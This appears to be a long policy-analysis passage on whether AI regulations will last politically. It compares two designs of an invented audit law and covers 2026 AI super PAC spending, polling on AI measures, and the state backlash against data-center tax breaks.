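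The inventories have outlasted two changes of president. In December 2022, before the second, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which requires agencies to keep the inventories for five years, so the administration that took office in 2025 could not end them with a memorandum. The notice and appeals requirements both came from an earlier memorandum. A 2025 memorandum dropped notice but kept appeals, so legal form doesn't fully explain which requirements last. Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish between an agency's duty and a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for government AI directs agencies to notify people who may be affected but states that it creates no enforceable right, so a person who receives no notice cannot use the framework to demand one.

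### A checklist, and one law written two ways

Patashnik and Weaver (2020) argue in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* that policy analysts usually ask whether a measure can pass but seldom ask whether it will build support afterwards. The checklist below applies that second question to an invented law, the Model Audit Act, which requires a yearly safety audit of every frontier model sold in the United States and covers eight developers.

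In version A, the developers pay six independent audit firms, at a cost of $15 million a year each. Each developer also pays a $5 million fee, which gives the supervising office a dedicated budget of $40 million. In version B, the developers audit themselves and send reports to an otherwise identical office that depends on Congress for its $40 million every year.

| Question about the design | Version A: paid auditors, dedicated fee | Version B: self-audits, annual budget |
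|---|---|---|
| Who would lose income if the law went? | Six audit firms and their staff | Only the office's staff |
| How soon do supporters benefit? | With the first audits | The public benefits later, if at all |
| What do people build around it? | Audit laboratories, specialist careers, contracts that require a certificate | Reporting teams inside the developers |
| Does it remove the opponents' old foothold? | Partly, since developers stop judging their own models | No |
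| Where does the money come from? | Developers' fees | Congress, every year |
| Can the president dismiss the head? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it lapse unless Congress acts? | No | The law stays, but its money runs out |
| What would disable it? | A new statute, or an office that stops enforcing | A smaller budget, or an office that stops enforcing |
| Who can insist on compliance? | The office, and customers with certificate clauses | The office alone |

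Repealing version A would save the eight developers $160 million a year between them. The auditors would lose $120 million in revenue, or $24 million in profit if their margin is 20 percent. The developers therefore have more than six times as much at stake and can easily outspend them. But the auditors employ people who read every proposed amendment, can explain its effects to a senator's staff, and are legislators' constituents. A bank that has written the audit certificate into its contracts may also object to losing it.

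Suppose a hostile majority takes over Congress four years later. Under version B, it can cut the office's budget to $4 million in a large spending bill, without any legislator voting specifically against safety. The reports would keep arriving, but nobody would read them. Under version A, the fees keep the office running until Congress changes the law. A simple majority might be able to abolish the fees through budget reconciliation, but repealing the duty to buy audits would probably take 60 votes in the Senate. Developers would still have to pay auditors even if the office closed, though only customers with certificate clauses would be likely to complain if a developer stopped.

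Version A's fee prevents a quiet budget cut, and its auditors make an open repeal more awkward. Neither prevents a president from appointing a head who approves everything. Version A also costs each developer $20 million a year, so developers would fight it much harder than version B, which is therefore more likely to become law.

### Objections and replies

Policy feedback can create opponents as well as supporters. Pierson cites David Vogel's account of the regulations Congress passed in the early 1970s. Because they applied across many industries, they made executives more aware of what they had in common and led to new and revived business lobbies, including the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019), likewise found that policies sometimes generate their own backlash. Jacobs and Weaver, in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2014),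 describe three ways this can happen. An organized group may suffer unexpected losses, politicians may play on voters' fear of loss, or new alternatives may make the existing policy look worse. For instance, cheap automated testing could make version A's $15 million audits look wasteful.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 is a difficult case for the view that a checklist of design features can predict which policies last. It passed by a large margin and gave new benefits, including prescription drug coverage, to older Americans, an unusually well-organized group. The richest of them were to pay up to $800 extra a year. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among the poorer people who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the act about a year later.

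Defenders of the design view can reply that drafting contributed to both backlashes. Charging the beneficiaries directly made the false claim about the $800 easier to believe. The regulations of the 1970s united business because they covered so much of it, whereas a rule that covers eight AI developers gives most other companies little reason to oppose it. This is a fair reply, although eight very rich developers may be able to fight the rule without much help.

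A body insulated by its supporters can also come to serve the people it was supposed to control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, protected the airlines it regulated. Pierson notes that government programs often depend on information and skilled staff that only the regulated groups have, which gives those groups influence over policy. In version A the developers pay the auditors, so an auditor who fails too many models may lose clients. The audit firms would still defend the law but would have no reason to defend strict audits. Patashnik and Zelizer quoted a similar assessment of Wall Street in 2013, that the banks appeared to want a weakened Dodd-Frank with enough government oversight left to give them cover.

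Drafters can reduce this danger by letting the office assign the auditors and set their fees. They have no equally good answer to hostile appointments. If nobody may dismiss a director for five years, a president who dislikes audits could use the last year in office to appoint one who intends to do nothing, and the next president could not replace that director for an entire term.

The strongest objection to the design view is that designers rarely get the design they want. Barney Frank, a sponsor of Dodd-Frank, wanted to merge two financial regulators, but the farm lobby's allies in Congress insisted on keeping them apart. The act also left much of its content to later rulemaking, where the industry could keep lobbying. By September 2013, 280 deadlines for rules had passed, and regulators had missed 61 percent of them. If each side gets the clauses it is strong enough to win, then the design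 only reflects the balance of power on the day of the vote, and that balance is the real cause of what follows.

Moe's argument partly supports this view. According to Wikisum's notes, he thought that the structural choices made when an agency is created usually last longer and matter more than later ones. If so, a temporary majority can create structures that it would be too weak to win later. Opponents also work to get hearing requirements or a divided structure into bills, which suggests that such provisions make a difference.

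A policy insulated from politics can still fail when no group has a reason to defend it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain Medicare spending. The board's recommendations were to take effect automatically unless Congress passed savings of its own. But the board offered no group a visible benefit, while critics called it a "rationing board" and industry groups lobbied to weaken it. Congress abolished it in 2018, before it had met.

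Social Security had the opposite history. Its first design was poor, but its supporters still controlled Congress in 1939 and again in 1950, and they fixed it. A drafter who cannot get a good design at first may therefore do better to plan for early amendment than to fight for every protection in the first bill. Even then, much depends on the opposing party. Patashnik and Zelizer attribute the survival of Social Security's repairs to President Eisenhower, a Republican who endorsed the program in the early 1950s, although nothing in the statute required him to.

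## The view that the contest between industry money and public opposition decides

If Social Security depended on Eisenhower's goodwill, an AI law may depend on a future president's. Some observers therefore expect an AI measure to last only while its supporters are politically stronger than its opponents, regardless of its type or how well Congress drafts it. For frontier AI, the opponents are mostly wealthy companies and investors. The supporters include most of the public, which dislikes AI but has seldom chosen candidates because of it.

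### Callander's race

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers' learning and the industry's political power. When people understand a technology well, a government can impose the right rules before the industry is strong enough to resist. Nobody yet knows the right rules for AI, and policymakers learn mostly by watching people use it. The industry gains political power as it grows, so by the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them.

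Suppose officials must watch the industry for four years to learn which safety rule works. The groups that want a rule can raise $100 million a year. Developers spend $20 million on politics in the first year and double that every year, reaching $160 million in the fourth. Developers therefore outspend the rule's supporters by the time officials know which rule to impose, and officials no longer have the power to impose it. Slowing the industry would not necessarily help, because Callander assumes that officials learn more slowly when the industry grows more slowly.

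He lists four sources of an industry's political strength: numbers (the votes of its workers and suppliers), message (how much sympathy the public has for it), money, and coverage (whether its votes are in places that decide elections). The AI industry has plenty of money but is weaker on the other three. Its developers employ few people compared with car makers or hospitals. In an October 2026 poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Data centers give the industry a presence in many districts, but in exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having one nearby.

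Industry money may still be enough to overcome public opposition. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US elections, as a warning. Politicians can safely ignore voters who have not heard of an issue or would not change their vote over it. Callander therefore follows Olson's advice to judge an issue by the weight of the interest groups on each side and not to rely too much on polls.

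One of Callander's remedies is to stop economic power from turning into political power. Congress could give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong, and the filibuster would then make it hard for a hostile majority to revoke that authority. Callander asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before rather than after the abuses of the 2000s. Congress could also pick an existing agency, as long as it does so clearly, because otherwise companies seek out the friendliest one. He accepts that the industry might capture the agency, but thinks this less likely if the agency is new and deals only with AI.

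His other remedy is to shape the industry so that no company has all the sources of political strength. Regulators could separate the firms with the most money from those that employ many people and have the public's sympathy. In the best case, rival firms would also lobby against each other and reveal what they know about AI's harms. But in earlier work, Callander and a colleague found that competition between developers makes it harder for officials to extract this information, and he doesn't explain in the chapter why lobbying would be different.

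The race also affects which technology wins. The first firms in the market are also the first to enter politics, where they can lobby for standards that suit their own approach. Later firms then have a reason to copy that approach even if they know a better one. A rule that a large developer supports may therefore be part of the problem, as Yandle argued about bootleggers.

### Who wants what

The AI industry has split politically without regulators causing it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund the side that wants light federal regulation, preferably one national system that overrides state laws. Saunders (2026), in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, attributes the coherence of this camp's Republican wing to its donors, its podcasts and its direct access to the White House. Libertarians agree with much of this camp's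 position, but not all of it. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) opposes a national ban on data centers but would let local communities reject them.

Anthropic is the main developer on the side favoring safety rules, and it helps fund a campaign network called Public First. OpenAI's position is harder to place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a federal AI agency to Congress in 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, report that Andreessen Horowitz reacted by warning the UK Parliament against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies. The Open Markets Institute, an antitrust group that rarely agrees with Marc Andreessen, gave Parliament a similar warning.

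OpenAI's staff are also divided. Brockman gave $25 million to the light-touch campaign, then withdrew a promise of $25 million more after a backlash from employees, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

Safety advocates want the government to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control. They have an uneasy alliance with left-wing populists, who care more about jobs, electricity bills and the power of large companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centers until Congress makes AI safe, shares out its profits and protects utility customers. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls safety a "very junior partner" in this coalition, and reports that a Sanders adviser accused safety groups of "coziness" with AI development. The two sides have also opposed each other in elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*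 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger in North Carolina.

Unions such as the United Auto Workers share Sanders's fear that AI will replace workers. They have more members and bigger lobbies than the safety groups, so the unions' priorities are likely to win when the two conflict. Right-wing populists such as Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon sound much like the left when they attack Silicon Valley but want different remedies. Hawley's bills, for example, concern the legal immunity of online platforms, whereas Democratic regulators tried to block mergers.

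National-security hawks want the United States to stay ahead of China, an aim that can support either side of a dispute about safety. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would benefit. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, introduced legislation on testing AI for nuclear risks.

Saunders maps the result as two crossing lines, with a pro-AI wing and an anti-AI wing in each party, and cautions that the map describes politicians and donors, not voters. A testing office could probably win support from safety advocates, some hawks and Anthropic. A tax on AI profits would depend much more on unions and the left.

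### What the money bought in 2026

Both sides of the industry used super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the network favoring light-touch regulation, started in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's committee, Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules, and rewarding allies in both parties. Public First followed a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

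Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the count. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, reported spending more than $63 million, but 10 of its 17 candidates won, a success rate of 59 percent compared with 85 percent for Leading the Future.

These rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97 percent chance of winning without its help and the other eight had even odds, about 43 would be expected to win anyway. If all 17 of Public First's candidates had even odds, eight or nine would be expected to win.

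Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the author of New York's frontier AI law, in a Democratic primary for the House in June. The super PAC spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. Months earlier, Leicht (2026) had predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Bores would probably lose simply because the field was crowded, and that his defeat would still give the super PAC a visible win. But the win also mobilized safety advocates and set off the revolt among OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, later said he would not give again.

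The two networks then largely withdrew. Sledge calculated from federal records that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. Eight days before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections and had recently reported $34 million in unspent cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said that primaries are a better place to make a candidate known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both explanations may be true, since few people vote in primaries and fewer follow them.

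The large exception was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on her race, and she lost to a Democrat. Democrats won across the country that night, so her defeat is not clear evidence that the industry's money was ineffective either. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, several times as much as both AI networks together.

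How winners act in office is a better test of influence than the number of wins, and the early signs are mixed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, whom the group also backed heavily, wants "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, emphasizes innovation and competitiveness, much as the group does. Counting winners also misses what may be the money's largest effect, which is on politicians who saw what happened to Bores and decided not to propose a bill.

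### What voters told pollsters

Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote. But many voters had other priorities. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their own area and still voted for Republican candidates.

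General dislike of AI does not translate directly into support for a particular measure. The polls below asked about measures separately. The survey firm Verasight (2026) questioned 1,690 adults in June. In a different June survey, described in its *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), it offered people a list of ideas. Quinnipiac University asked about safety benchmarks in a poll that Elbalad News reported in Arabic in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) covered a July survey about an agency.

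| Instrument | What the pollsters asked about, in substance | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Letting the federal government block the release of any AI system deemed risky | 81% support | Verasight |
| Licence | Making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks, even if this slows development | 86% support | Elbalad News |
| Windfall tax or public stake | Making AI firms transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund | 69% support; 64% when the question named Sanders | Verasight |
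| Windfall tax or public stake | A tax-and-dividend plan, on a list where people checked every idea they would ask policymakers to adopt | 39.9%, the most popular idea on the list | Verasight |
| New agency | A federal agency to regulate AI | Strong support in both parties | Baeza Garcia |
| Compute subsidy (nearest question) | Building new data centers in the United States | About two-thirds oppose | Political Wire |

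The way the questions were asked may explain much of the gap between the two results on sharing AI's profits. People can easily agree with a single proposal, but checking an item on a list takes a little more interest. The proposals also differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, a campaign that needs people to call their senators should plan for support closer to 40 percent than 69 percent.

Answers also depend on what else a question brings to mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, yet 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China. Thirty percent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted to slow it down. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most people wanted to slow AI but very few wanted to stop it. Opponents of a licence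 will argue that it helps China, which could reduce support. Support held in one such test, when Quinnipiac's question on benchmarks mentioned slower development and 86 percent still agreed.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

A measure is less at risk from an election if both parties support it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed legislation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Republicans and Democrats agreed that it was better to start regulating AI than to wait, and they similarly supported public money for AI research and required risk assessments. They disagreed about the size and power of government. Support for building up the government's own AI expertise was 31 percentage points lower among Republicans, and 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal regulation,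 compared with 67 percent of Democrats. This suggests that subsidies and testing requirements can attract both parties more easily than licences and new agencies.

In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. That agreement broke down two years later, when a bloc of Republicans opposed an amendment that only required some employers to report applicants' race. Idaho's legislature voted unanimously to open courts' risk-scoring tools to public inspection after the bill's sponsor dropped a requirement to prove the tools free of bias. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts relied on such scores, helped draft the law.

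Jacobson and colleagues expected agreement to shrink as AI developers learned to coordinate their lobbying. Their survey predates ChatGPT, only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted replied, and their cases include only measures that passed. Later events fit their expectation, but the survey's percentages are too old and uncertain to apply to today's legislators.

Evidence from other countries covers a longer period and a narrower subject. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and to record what each speaker proposed. They then checked the model's labels against human coders' labels. Of the responses speakers mentioned, 55 percent concerned investment and adoption, 22 percent regulation or restriction,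 21 percent training and 2 percent compensation for workers.

Parties disagreed over whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear position called it a threat to work. The radical right, whose voters include many workers exposed to automation, talked about AI in almost the same way as mainstream conservatives. Governing parties were more favorable to AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology. If winning office makes a party more favorable to AI, which Chueri and Törnberg do not claim, a party that campaigns against AI companies may be milder once it governs.

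The 2 percent figure does not mean that parliaments have no interest in taxing AI, because the coders counted taxes on job-replacing automation as regulation and the study left out speeches on AI unrelated to work. The study also measured what politicians say, and they may vote differently.

Concern about AI crosses party lines among American voters. In a poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, and few people thought either party was better at handling it. In a separate summary of its June survey, Verasight (2026) found that 48 percent of Republicans supported the stock transfer even when the question named Sanders. But dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against the technology industry. If opposition to the industry becomes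 the party's identity, Republicans may oppose AI rules because Democrats wrote them, and those rules would be in danger whenever Republicans return to power.

### When voters are watching, and when they are not

Industry money has an advantage in Congress because stopping a law is easier than passing one. A bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, while its opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded advocates of regulation that they would need 60 Senate votes. The group may not have won many close races, but access to a few dozen legislators could be enough to block or weaken a bill.

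Once a law has passed, the filibuster protects it from repeal. Lobbying money probably has more effect on budgets, appointments and the details of rules, which few voters follow.

Voters can outweigh industry money when they are paying attention. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws was one example, and Donalds's decision to support state rules may be another. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told reporters after the midterms that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Olson's advice to trust interest groups over polls worked poorly in those cases, because a large majority with a strong opinion can threaten politicians even if nobody has organized it.

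Public attention to AI may not last long enough to protect a law. Saunders points out that voters rank AI well below inflation, health care and immigration. Leicht replies that worries about AI often appear in polls under other names, such as jobs and inequality, and expects them to grow. But he predicted only a short opening for federal legislation after the midterms, closing around the start of the presidential primaries in late 2027. Candidates who want to campaign on an issue have little reason to settle it. A law passed during that opening would then have to survive years when people think Congress has dealt with the problem. Opposition may persist better where the burden is local and continuing, as with the data centers that many towns voted to restrict.

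This view easily becomes circular, because anyone can say after the fact that the winning side must have been stronger. Testing it would require measuring each side's spending, membership and public attention before the outcome, then checking whether changes in that balance predict which measures survive. If the view is right, two similar licensing laws should fare differently when voters lose interest in one and stay angry about the other. A law that got hardly any public attention but kept its budget and full force through years of heavy lobbying would be strong evidence against the view, and would suggest that the law's design or type had protected it. The contest also depends partly on the measures themselves. Callander's own first remedy is an agency that Congress designs to be hard to dismantle, which would make little sense if only political strength mattered.

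## Compute subsidies and the opposition to data centers

Judged by type, compute subsidies should be the safest of the four instruments, and until recently American ones fit that prediction. But in 2026, state tax breaks for data centers became one of the most disputed policies in the country, while federal subsidies for chip factories drew far less opposition.

### Five kinds of subsidy

Governments help to pay for compute in five main ways:

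- Grants and tax credits help companies build chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants and a credit worth 25 percent of a company's investment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025.
- Sales-tax exemptions let data center developers buy servers and other equipment without paying state sales tax, often 6 or 7 percent. Thirty-eight states offered data centers some kind of tax incentive in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *States Reconsider Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026).
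- Fast depreciation lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable income at once instead of over several years. Congress made this permanent in 2025.
- Public computing programs give users cheap or free access, as California plans to do with CalCompute. The European Union wants to support large clusters called AI Gigafactories, but more than a year after the announcement nobody had started building one. Shenzhen, in China, spends 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year on companies' computing bills.
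- Loans and loan guarantees make borrowing cheaper. In November 2025 the US Energy Department lent up to $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy.

State officials badly underestimated the cost of the sales-tax exemptions. The figures below come from Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets* for Virginia and Ohio, AJC's *Data Surge* (2026) for Texas, and AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you* for Georgia.

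| State | Earlier estimate of the yearly cost | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $1.5 million, made in 2008 | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Ohio | $136 million for fiscal 2025 | More than $1.5 billion |
| Texas | About $130 million for 2025 | More than $1 billion |
| Georgia | About $330 million for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion |

When a state exempts servers from sales tax, the revenue it gives up grows with companies' purchases, without another vote by the legislature. A state with a 6 percent sales tax gives up $6 million when companies buy $100 million of servers and $600 million when they buy $10 billion. Companies also replace their best servers about every three years and claim the exemption again each time. Virginia's lawmakers expected in 2008 to give up about 20 cents per resident each year, but by 2025 the state was giving up about $180 per resident.

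In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (2026), written for the National Taxpayers Union, tax specialist Jared Walczak argues that "subsidy" is the wrong word for data centers' sales tax exemptions because a sales tax should fall on the final buyer. If a state taxes the servers that run a grocery chain's stock system, part of that tax ends up in the price of food, even if the state exempts food. Forty-six states either exempt factory machinery automatically or have no sales tax. Data centers usually have to promise jobs and investment to get the same treatment, and Walczak thinks these conditions made an ordinary tax rule look like a favor. He says nobody objects to Texas's exemption for manufacturers, through which the state gives up $11.5 billion a year.

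He is probably right that the label made the exemptions an easier target. But some data centers get better terms than factories do. Ohio signed agreements that promise Amazon, Meta and Google full exemptions for up to four decades, whereas a legislature can tax factory machinery at any time.

### Who gains from a subsidy

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, use a mathematical model to study who benefits when a government pays part of the compute bill. In it, one developer sells access to a general-purpose AI model to two competing firms, which fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and sell the result to consumers. The firms pay the developer once for the fine-tuning and again each time they use the finished model.

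The subsidy lowers the developer's costs, so the developer charges less for fine-tuning. The two firms respond by using more data, their products improve, and consumers buy more. The developer then raises the price of using the model. Its profit always rises, but the firms' profits can fall if compute is already expensive.

Suppose a legal-software company fine-tunes a model on 20 batches of documents at $500,000 a batch. A subsidy lowers the price to $400,000, and the company spends the $2 million it saves on five more batches. The better product brings in $6 million more in sales, but the company spends $3 million preparing the extra documents and pays $4 million more to use the model, so it ends up $1 million worse off. If it had not expanded, it would still have paid the higher price for using the model and would have lost customers to its rival.

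Consumers always gain in the model, but their gain exceeds the public cost only when compute and data preparation are fairly cheap and the subsidy rate is not too high. Real developers have competitors, which makes it harder to raise prices, so the model probably overstates how much of the benefit they would keep. Still, it suggests that the AI industry won't defend compute subsidies as one group. A developer has a clear reason to lobby for them, while a start-up that builds on the developer's AI model may not.

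State tax breaks seem to matter less to developers than their lobbying suggests. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models a 100-megawatt American AI data center worth about $10 billion over its life. Losing typical state tax incentives would cut that value by $338 million, and losing fast depreciation would cut it by $61 million. A one-year delay would cost about $550 million. At that rate, a developer should be willing to give up its state tax breaks to open eight months sooner. The paper advises governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry.

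They call their conclusions tentative because the model relies mostly on public data and disputable assumptions. The assumption about profits matters most. The data center in their model earns nearly $200 million a month at first. Walczak cites a less profitable one, with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit a year. Sales tax on replacement equipment would take about 29 percent of its profits. A state that ends its exemption may therefore lose ordinary data centers and keep the ones that run frontier AI.

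### How the costs became visible

Sales-tax exemptions for data centers drew little attention for several years, according to SAN's *Inside the new battleground in the clash over data centers*. News From The States' *Many states don't report losses* reports that fourteen states still do not disclose what the exemptions cost. People noticed the buildings before the exemptions, and neighbors complained about noise, water use and generator exhaust. A few thousand people living near a site had much more at stake than the average taxpayer.

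Opposition to data centers also spreads through power bills. A utility that has to build power plants and lines for a data center recovers the money from its customers, and regulators decide how to divide the cost. If the new equipment costs $200 million a year, the data center pays half, and two million households share the rest, each household pays $50 more a year, through a bill that people read every month. In November 2025, Georgia voters elected two Democrats to the commission that sets the state's electricity rates. One of them, Peter Hubbard, told WIRED that voters raised affordability most often and data centers "a very close second."

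WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) also cites figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition. Local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, then $98 billion between March and June 2025. Some of the increase reflects the larger number of projects. Carnegie estimates that even a delay is expensive.

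The tax breaks became a public issue once reporters and campaigners could say who was losing the money. Signal Ohio, a news outlet, reported that the state's exemption had cost about 11 times the estimate. *Data center tax breaks cost Ohio schools* (Halbert, 2026) found that the exemption cost more than the yearly gap in school funding. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, estimated that three projects in Missouri would cost public schools $2.3 billion over 20 years, according to KCUR's *Data center tax breaks will cost Missouri schools $2.3 billion* (2026). One of the three is in Independence, where voters removed a city council member who had approved the local incentives. By this point both sides had organized, and the issue had moved from what Wilson calls client politics to interest-group politics.

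### The two coalitions

The companies that own data centers lead the defense. Their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, warned that ending Virginia's exemption would "effectively halt investment" there. Building-trades unions want the construction work, though other unions fear AI will replace their members. President Trump has also defended data centers, but early in 2026 he said technology companies must "pay their own way", as Fitzgerald reports in *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states*. Later that year he told voters that places that turned data centers away would face "poverty, crime, and squalor."

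Some local governments have more to lose than the companies do. Loudoun County, Virginia, expected $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers in 2026, according to Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*. Walczak puts their share of the county's revenue at almost 45 percent, from about 3 percent of its land. The county collects the property tax while the state gives up most of the sales tax, so a county official and a state senator can reach opposite conclusions about the same data center.

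The opposition brings together people who agree on little else. Environmental justice groups in Memphis, many of them led by Black residents, fought the pollution from an xAI data center before most of the country had heard of the issue. Good Jobs First and school advocates object to the lost revenue. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* calls for a federal law that would disqualify data centers from state and local incentives. Conservative residents of rural counties often care more about farmland and local control. This mixture helps in blocking a data center, because each group can oppose it for its own reasons, but it is less helpful when legislators have to write a replacement policy.

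Some politicians have tried to split the opposing coalition by setting conditions under which companies could build. Amy Acton, the Democrat who won Ohio's governorship in November 2026, supports a moratorium on data centers unless companies pay all their utility costs and hire only union labor, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*. If companies accepted, ratepayers and building unions would get most of what they want, but neighbors worried about noise or water would not.

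### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on data centers, according to a count by CNBC and the elections site Ballotpedia. They sided against the industry on 40 of them, Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Other trackers counted slightly different numbers of measures but found the same pattern.

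Ohio had 21 of the measures. Many capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data center but excludes the largest AI sites. Others required voters' consent or paused construction for periods such as 180 days. At least six places banned data centers outright. In Kansas, voters approved a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

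Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development where it was on the ballot. According to an opposition group, technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. But the places that voted were not typical, because citizens put more than half of the measures on the ballot themselves, and people usually gather signatures where they expect to win. A statewide poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026), so a statewide vote would have been much closer.

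Nearly all of these votes restricted construction and left state subsidies alone. An Ohio township can keep a data center out but cannot change the state's sales-tax exemption, so the same company can build in the next county and still buy its servers tax-free. Ending an exemption makes a data center more expensive but doesn't block it. Carnegie's estimates suggest that companies should fear restrictions more, because a restriction can delay a project by years.

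Projects that already have approval may even benefit from the restrictions. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects them from later measures, and that their owners may be able to charge higher rents once new competitors cannot build. Like the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, those owners have a financial reason to leave the restrictions in place, so the restrictions could outlast the anger that produced them.

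### What the states did about the money

State legislators and governors acted against the subsidies separately, mostly before the election. Lawmakers in 28 states introduced bills in early 2026 to scale back or modify incentives, and at least nine states considered repeal. By autumn, officials in more than 10 states had acted to limit the tax breaks, according to Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks*. Most limited the tax breaks for new projects.

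| State | What officials did | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | The governor paused new exemptions in May 2026 | Existing agreements, some lasting up to 40 years |
| Virginia | The Senate voted for repeal, but the final budget added a temporary tax on data centers' electricity instead | The whole exemption, until 2035 |
| New Jersey | Legislators canceled the remaining $250 million of a $500 million tax credit | Nothing beyond the first $250 million |
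| Washington | Legislators ended the exemption for replacement servers | The exemption for new servers, which the governor wants to end |
| Minnesota | Legislators ended the exemption for electricity in 2025 | A refund of sales tax on qualifying servers |

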